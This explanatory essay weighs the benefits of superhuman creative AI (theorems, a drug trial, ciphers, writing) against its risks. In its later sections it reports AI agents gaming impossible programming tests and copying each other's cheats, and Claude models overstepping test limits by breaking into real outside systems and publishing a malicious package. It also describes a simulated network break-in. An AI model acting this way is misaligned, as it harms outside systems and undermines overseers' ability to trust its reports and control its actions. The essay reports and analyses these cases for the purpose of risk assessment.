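# Whether superhuman creative AI is worth its risks

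## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Superhuman creative AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human experts at work that depends on finding something new, such as proving a theorem or designing a drug. Such systems already exist in parts of mathematics. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether the benefits are worth the dangers, which some say include the end of humanity. Their arguments draw on economics, the philosophy of risk, and the practice of the few companies that build the systems.

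GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good first example. During its development, OpenAI tried an internal version on open research problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists ten results, all on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. One proves that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Another sets new upper limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. The model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then rewrote each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The computing used to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for an earlier model.

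The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra a different task, which was to break into a simulated company network named Zero Energy, the hardest the institute had built. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Astra and its successor got in on every completed run, without human help, along routes that the testers had not planted. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never got in. The successor's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Real attackers would have a harder time, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

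The question is whether we would want such a system built. The answer depends partly on whether its ability to prove theorems can be separated from its ability to plan break-ins, and people disagree about that. If the two can't be separated, anyone who wants the theorems has to decide how much danger to accept.

### Creative, superhuman, superintelligent

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who studied computers and creativity for decades, proposed the test of creativity that most of the field uses. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), she counts an idea or artifact as creative if it is "new, surprising, and valuable". She uses "ideas" broadly, to include concepts, poems and music (*Creativity in a Nutshell*, Interalia Magazine). A random string of notes is new but probably worthless. The correct product of two large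 numbers may be new and useful, but it isn't surprising.

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives a shorter definition that leaves out surprise and keeps only novelty and value. This version is more useful for identifying creative domains, because surprise depends a good deal on the observer. A creative domain is a field where success means producing something both new and valuable, such as mathematics, science, design, writing, or music. Value also depends on the observer, and that is a more awkward problem here, since a new way into a company's network is valuable to someone who wants to rob it.

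Boden also distinguished three forms of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, exploratory creativity searches within an accepted style or set of rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. She thought AI could model all three, but she regarded whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question with no clear answer. The trade-off between benefit and danger does not depend on the answer, because a correct proof is still correct and an effective drug still works whether or not the system that found it is "really" creative.

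A system is superhuman at a kind of task if it outperforms the best human experts at it. The term has to refer to a specific kind of task because ability is uneven even within one subject. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved only two (3%), but human mathematicians had solved none. The score still gives some idea of how often the model fails, which OpenAI's list of ten does not, because it is a selection of successes.

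Superintelligence is a much stronger notion. It means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that even the leading companies' unreleased models are not superintelligent. People often confuse the two terms, so they treat evidence about a superhuman AI mathematician as a forecast about superintelligence, or doubt results that a computer has already checked because they doubt superintelligence.

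Some people object to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that it means "human, but more so". Nobody calls airplanes or cheetahs superhuman, although both are faster than any person. On her account, Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely, whereas an AI system feels nothing. At a conference in 2023, she raised this objection with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of losing control to superhuman AI. He defines it as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Bengio replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" Vallor accepted that brains might compute but denied that being human comes down to completing tasks. She thinks that people who talk this way gradually come to see themselves as slow machines.

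Vallor agrees with Bengio that unpredictable AI in critical infrastructure needs much better governance. Her view that AI systems lack experience has little effect on how to weigh the risks, because a break-in to a network does the same damage whether or not the system responsible feels anything. Her complaint about tasks has more force. Counting only theorems, medicines and income as the gains from creative AI leaves out whatever people get from doing mathematics or making music themselves, which may be worth a lot.

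### Risk, and a way of doing the sum

A catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths or the breakdown of services that whole countries depend on. Humanity could recover from most catastrophes. An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from, either extinction or a permanent collapse of its prospects.

Encryption shows where the line falls. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, describe what might follow if AI found a practical, fast way to solve any problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. Medicine and logistics could leap ahead, and widely used encryption, which protects bank transfers and state secrets, could fail. That might well be a catastrophe. It would probably not be an existential one, because people could fall back on other methods, at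 great cost. (No AI has publicly broken widely used modern encryption, and most computer scientists doubt that such a general method exists.)

The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. It can be used to compare a likely gain with an unlikely disaster. Suppose the world is worth 100 if nobody builds some new system, 125 if people build it and it works, and 0 if it causes a catastrophe that ends everything. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, building has an expected value of 0.9 × 125 + 0.1 × 0 = 112.5, which is better than the 100 from not building. With a 25% chance, the expected value is 93.75, which is worse. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the two options are equal when 125 × (1 − p) = 100, which gives p = 20%. This is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which building is no worse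 than not building.

A cutoff of 20% would strike many people as reckless, but it depends on how much success would improve the world and whose lives are counted. If success makes the world worth 105 instead of 125, the cutoff drops to just under 5%. Counting future generations can lower it much further. Suppose their lives are worth another 10,000, which extinction would wipe out, and the system's gain is again 25 but goes only to people alive today. Refraining is then worth 10,100 and success 10,125, so the cutoff is about one in 400. If future people would also be a quarter better off, the cutoff returns to 20%. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on the choice.

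Cost-benefit analysis means choosing between options by comparing the total expected gains and losses of each on one scale. Its strength is that it makes trade-offs explicit. It requires a common measure for things as different as a mathematical proof and a death, as well as the probability of each outcome.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. They range from mild rules, under which uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, to strict ones that would forbid an activity until its backers prove it safe. The rules are most appealing when nobody can say how likely the harm is, which is arguably the case with advanced AI.

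### Developing, releasing, allowing

People who argue about whether AI like Astra is "worth the risk" often have different decisions in mind. One is whether to develop a kind of system at all. Another is whether to release a particular model once it exists, and a third is which uses to allow, and to whom.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. The measures in its *Safety overview* (2026) include stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions, and an evaluation of its behaviour that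 can block even internal use.

Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told her. People less often notice that unreleased models can also bring benefits, since a company can publish a theorem without releasing the model that found it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and OpenAI had its ten results before Astra had any customers.

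Release comes in degrees. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, then gave a limited set of organisations access to the model before offering it to paying customers. It kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A developer's decisions about use can turn one model into two products. In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. With Fable, separate AI systems screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. With Mythos, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology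 and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

An argument that supports one of these decisions may not support another. Filtering customers' requests does not protect against a model that escapes control inside the laboratory. The risk of misuse by customers is a reason to restrict access, but not by itself a reason to stop training.

### Two questions

Do the benefits of superhuman creative AI justify its dangers? One answer is that they do whenever the risk is below a certain cutoff. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* describes models by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who finds that the cutoff depends heavily on people's tolerance for risk and on whether AI would also lengthen their lives. Others reply that the real choice is about timing, and that it may be better to wait until the systems are safer. Those who favour precaution hold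 that, because the probabilities are unknown, the chance of an irreversible disaster should count for more than any calculation can show. Some insiders at AI companies think researchers can solve the problem of control, which would remove much of the conflict. A further objection, which no estimate of the benefits can answer, is that the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.

The other question is whether to judge the dangers together or separately. Most regulation is piecemeal, accepting or rejecting each system, capability or risk on its own. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) expected much AI policy to be similar, covering specific uses or technologies rather than the whole field. Several developers consider marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to those that already exist. Both approaches conflict with the view that only the total risk matters,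 because humanity can go extinct only once and many small risks may add up to a large one. A compromise would handle ordinary harms case by case and set a single limit for existential ones.

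## What do people gain from superhuman creative AI?

The gains so far are mostly theorems. The largest gains would come in medicine, but most of those are still forecasts. In the arts it isn't clear that people have gained anything on balance.

### Three theorems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published several hundred mathematical results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had posed. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. They put the cost, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model failed on about nine problems in ten, but even if each failure cost as much as a success, the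 total would be less than $11,000 per success.

Three later results settled more famous problems. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns waves, which can pile up sharply at one point, as when ripples from the rim of a round pool meet in the middle. Sogge conjectured that extreme focusing can't last, so a wave's average concentration over a stretch of time is much lower than its peak. OpenAI's model produced a proof for every dimension on October 18, and the company had a Lean version the next day, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). The proof also settles two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a shape can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. For now, these results are useful for doing more mathematics. OpenAI's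 *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data", which people still have to turn into understanding.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The standard estimate misses that count by 130, and the hypothesis allows a miss of about 550, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*. Riemann's claim is, in effect, that the error stays within a similarly narrow band however far anyone counts. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved it with Claude, announced the result on November 20. By his account, he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann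 hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, hundreds of theorems that assumed it hold unconditionally. The proof has almost no effect outside mathematics. Many people asked whether it breaks encryption, and cryptographer Sophie Schmieg's short answer in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) is that it means "nothing at all" for cryptography.

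Mathematicians usually get both certainty and an explanation from a proof. So far, the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has given them only certainty. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The AI's explanation in ordinary language exceeds 250,000 pages (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The same essay cites Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who wants the profession to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting proofs. If Tao is right, a good part of the benefit hasn't arrived yet, and people will have to do some of the work to get it.

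In December, OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space which matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, meaning without corners or infinitely steep places in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is smooth, while its inverse has a vertical tangent at zero. That function matches two lines continuously but not smoothly, though another function matches the same lines smoothly. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find a space that matches the sphere continuously but has no smooth match to it at all. Lean has checked one such "exotic" sphere. The accompanying papers, which topologists have begun reading, argue that there are infinitely many. Topologists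 now know that the four-dimensional sphere has more than one smooth structure, and can ask how many there are and how to tell them apart.

Some mathematicians did not welcome OpenAI's October release. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Experts expect graduate students to suffer most, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). A student who has spent three years on a problem gains little from seeing a machine solve it for a few hundred dollars.

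### Old letters

In October 2026 Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, taken from a 1969 French Army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours. The letter lists the positions of French and allied troops. *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (The News International, 2026) notes that different specialists normally do the transcription and the codebreaking.

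Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026). A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." The report says so many ciphers were left to crack because the traditional methods, though they work, take a lot of time, and historians had more important things to do. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church said.

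Some of these solutions may be wrong, and historians have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify them. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) passed on the news that Claude had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and the first reader to comment linked to a refutation.

People may gain more from AI that does plain transcription than from superhuman creative AI. At Notre Dame in Paris, an AI system has been transcribing 14,600 pages of medieval Latin minutes, which would take people several decades. It reads 88% to 94% of the characters correctly. The system is useful because it is fast, which has little to do with superhuman creativity. The same is true of much of what people credit to advanced AI.

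### A drug in its last trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. This result is encouraging but preliminary, because each group had fewer than 20 patients.

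On September 9, 2026, the first patient received a dose in Insilico Medicine's Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company can ask for approval. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

More intelligence would not shorten that wait by much. Lung capacity in this disease falls by perhaps 200 millilitres a year, and the rate varies widely between patients, so researchers need many patients and many months to tell a real effect from chance. Some side effects also take time to appear. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they don't work in people. A designer who could better predict which drugs would work would prevent many failed trials, but researchers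 would still have to run the successful ones.

### The economy

The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effect of the stock market boom included. The figure is small for such a large investment because most of the money goes on imports.

The 0.3% is better counted as part of the cost of creative AI than as a benefit, because building a data centre raises GDP whether or not its models ever do anything useful. The benefit would show up as higher productivity, with people producing more per hour of work, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large".

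### Writing and music

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty than those by writers who worked alone, and the least creative writers improved the most. But the AI-assisted stories were more like one another, so readers as a group got less variety even though each writer had a good reason to take the help.

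GPT-4 is now an old model, and in that study it only made suggestions. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI directly with trained writers. Graduates and students of creative writing programmes, and several AI models, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them expert writers, chose between pairs of excerpts without knowing which was AI-written. When the models were given only instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing (an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference). After the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the expert readers preferred the AI's excerpts, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for closeness to the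 author's style. The median cost was $81 per author.

That reversal is striking, but it falls short of superhuman writing. The human competitors were not the prize-winning authors. A 450-word excerpt doesn't test whether a writer can sustain a novel, and the AI's success depended on someone else's body of work. In Boden's terms, this is at most exploratory creativity, a search within an existing style.

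*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) found the same gap between the typical and the best. It compared AI models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model. The test is very different from making art, and the models were already old when the study came out, so newer ones may do better.

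Most of the evidence on AI music is about whether listeners can tell it from human music. In 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to tell which ones AI had made. This shows that AI music can pass for human music, but not that people enjoy it more or that they had too few songs before.

Some artists have already lost income. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT came out, those in the most exposed kinds of work, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. CISAC, an international body that represents creators, forecast in 2024 that musicians could have 24% of their income at risk by 2028. CISAC has an interest in the forecast, but some loss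 of income is plausible when an imitation of a prize-winning author costs $81.

Part of the loss is a transfer, as an economist might point out, because a writer's lost fee is a client's saving and the two cancel out in the total. But the writer is still worse off, and no one's saving offsets the loss of variety.

### The optimistic forecast

The fullest account of the possible benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. It describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work in millions of copies. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026. He expects biology and medicine to make as much progress in the five to ten years after it arrives as people alone would have made in 50 to 100. That would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more,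 and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He also hopes for very fast economic growth in poor countries.

Two years later, Amodei's 2024 prediction that powerful AI would prove unsolved theorems looks right. There is no comparable evidence for his prediction that it would write extremely good novels. The economic gains have barely begun. It is too early to say his predictions about medicine were wrong, because the five to ten years he gave them start only when powerful AI exists, and it is debatable whether it does.

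Success in mathematics is only limited evidence of what AI can do in medicine. Amodei himself lists the speed of the physical world, missing data, and human institutions among the things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Medicine faces all of these obstacles, while mathematics faces almost none. A model can try a mathematical argument, find that it fails, and try another without waiting for a cell to divide, and Lean can check the final version.

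Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only weakly, so researchers need a lot of data to see any effect. A drug that plainly cured people would need fewer patients and less time to test. This seems right, but nobody has yet shown that AI will find drugs with much larger effects. Rentosertib can't settle that question, because Insilico developed it with specialised software from years before the current models.

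### What would have happened anyway

If AI proves a theorem that somebody would have proved next year, the benefit is having the theorem a year earlier. The counterfactual test applies this reasoning to every gain by counting only the difference from what people, or weaker AI, would have achieved without the system. The test is hard to apply because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

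AI may have brought the proof of the Riemann hypothesis forward by decades. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. Those forecasters presumably allowed for help from AI, so people alone might have needed decades more. One mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a separate 940-page attempt but says it is far from ready. Suppose Claude brought the proof forward by 50 years. Mathematicians could already prove theorems by assuming the hypothesis was true, so what they gained was certainty and perhaps, eventually, new methods, if somebody can extract them from the proof's 17 million lines. This is a real gain for mathematics, but nearly everybody else benefits little.

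For the four-dimensional sphere, it is less clear what people would have achieved without the model. One of the model's two proofs follows a programme that people had started. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, is delighted that the proof uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with two colleagues. Topologists might have completed the programme themselves, but such programmes sometimes stall, and Morrison has since left research mathematics. Local smoothing is a similar case, since people had proved it in two dimensions in 2019 and had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025.

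Insilico reports that it took about 18 months to go from choosing rentosertib's target to naming the molecule, which it compares with a usual two and a half to four years. If the drug works, patients get it perhaps one to two and a half years sooner. The gain is larger if no one else would have tried that protein, and smaller to the extent that other treatments already help, because patients benefit only from what rentosertib adds to them. In October 2025, US regulators approved nerandomilast, a new drug for the same disease that came from an ordinary research programme.

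The comparison with weaker AI matters even more here, because Insilico's software was specialised. It could not plan a break-in to a company's network, and producing rentosertib did not require anything like Astra. So even if the drug succeeds, it is evidence for narrow AI in medicine. It supports the case for riskier general systems only if they find drugs that narrow ones would miss.

### Proofs against lives

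Better proofs and better art might justify some risk to people's lives. People constantly accept small risks for such things. They drive to concerts, and builders have died putting up cathedrals and opera houses. A rule that no amount of beauty or knowledge can justify any risk of death would also forbid most theatres from operating.

With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is eight million expected deaths, before counting future generations. It is hard to believe that the public, or many mathematicians, would accept that risk to settle the Riemann hypothesis. They might accept one in a billion, which is eight expected deaths. A gain to culture can justify some risk, but almost certainly not one as large as people who worry about extinction have in mind.

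A single good drug would not outweigh even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Suppose rentosertib gives 50,000 patients a year one extra year of life each, and AI brings it forward by two years. That adds 100,000 years of life. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, or 320,000 expected years of life lost if each person would have lived another 40 years.

Amodei's forecast implies far larger gains. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI brought a 95% reduction forward by ten years, it would prevent or delay about 95 million deaths, which is more than the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction. The comparison is less favourable in years of life, because many cancer patients are old. Growth that lifted poor countries out of poverty could save a similar number of lives. The number of lives that could be saved is also why economic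 models of the trade-off give so much weight to longer lives.

The theorems might matter for medicine, since a system that can find a new idea in topology might also find one in cell biology. But that makes them evidence of what the systems will do next, and the case for accepting the risk still rests on saving lives. That case holds only if saving those lives depends on the more dangerous systems, and the drug that has come furthest did not depend on them.

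## Does the danger come from the same ability as the benefit?

Much of the danger comes from the same ability as the benefit. An AI system that can find an answer nobody thought of can also find a way of scoring well that nobody wanted, or an answer that is dangerous in itself. But the ability isn't always dangerous, and one of its most famous early products was harmless.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone so far from the edge of the board that some expert commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose that move about one time in 10,000. It won that game and later the match, four games to one.

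Developers still use the process behind that move, in more elaborate forms. They set a task and a way to score attempts, which in Go was whether the system won or lost. The system makes a huge number of attempts, and training makes whatever it did in the successful ones more likely. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a match, it also looked ahead through continuations and chose the move that seemed most likely to win. Its developers didn't need to know which moves were good, because they only had to recognise a win.

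The process works well when the score measures what people want. Also in 2016, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players. Researchers call this reward hacking, which is getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

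More search makes a system more likely to find both brilliant solutions and ways to cheat. Suppose that one option in a million is a brilliant solution and another is a cheat that scores just as well. A system that tries 100 options at random has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding the brilliant solution, and the same chance of finding the cheat. A system that tries ten million will almost certainly find both. Real systems are guided by some sense of what will score well, and improving that sense helps them find either one. Once a system has found both, which one it learns to use depends on the scoring, and if the cheat takes less effort, the system will probably learn to cheat.

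This helps explain why mathematics has gone so well. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, which leaves a system very little to exploit. The main gap is that a system could prove a theorem slightly different from the one people meant, so somebody still has to read the theorem's statement. Most other work has no check nearly as strict.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Current models still cheat, and cheating spreads among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, each a model session that could read files, write code and run tests. Every agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs. An agent that found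 the task impossible was supposed to stop and explain why.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one extra sentence, given only to the teams, saying that the system would accept any program that passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they got that sentence, while team agents cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

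Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

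The spread of cheating is mainly evidence about imitation, because copying a teammate's trick takes little creativity. The agents that cheated when the record was empty are better evidence about creativity, since they had no trick to copy. But cheating was the only way they could pass, whereas ordinary work usually has an honest solution.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, which is the most useful result for judging whether ability and danger come together. When the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It is a much stronger programmer than GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that cheated 86% of the time after seeing one accepted cheat. So a model can be very good at finding solutions and still refuse a forbidden one. It is less certain that this would hold in other kinds of work. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude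 Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### Four break-ins

Opus 4.7 was also one of four Claude models that broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents in September 2026. Each test measured hacking ability by asking the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

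Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real, but in most reruns it carried on. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

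Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. To test the first tendency in Mythos 5, researchers restarted the run from various points and edited what the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

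The incidents are weak evidence about how Claude behaves when a chemist asks it for help, because Anthropic had told these models to hack something. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. In a way, that is worrying, because the models were only working on a hard problem for many hours and trying one route after another. The same kind of persistence makes them useful, and it is how the Napoleonic cipher was broken.

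Like Vaid's programming problems, the exercise that Mythos 5 faced seems to have offered no permitted way to succeed. The right response to both was to give up and report the problem. A system rewarded only for success presumably gets little practice at giving up.

Better training seems to help. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If harmful persistence were an unavoidable result of ability, the rate should not have fallen by more than half. But 30% is still high, and the newer models may behave differently outside a simulation. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

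### When the right answer is dangerous

A system can also find something dangerous while doing exactly what people asked. Better training wouldn't help, because the harm comes from the discovery itself. Codebreaking is the clearest example, although one result that sounded alarming in October 2026 turned out to threaten very little.

That result concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero, so adding a certain number of variables would always double the work. OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, in proportion to n × log log n / √log n. An internal Claude model also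 found a refutation, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents.

Researchers gained a surprising algorithm, but it refuted the hypothesis that many other results relied on. Those results were theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard". The problems may still be hard, but the theorems no longer give any reason to think so. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new method does not help with many related problems, including the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

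The refutation doesn't endanger encryption. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. The answer is at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. On any problem that fits in a computer, therefore, the algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search. (Szeider also checked the Lean statement and found that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.)

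RSA is a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. It relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages or forge the signatures. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys when the public number is 1,024 bits long, or about 309 digits. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

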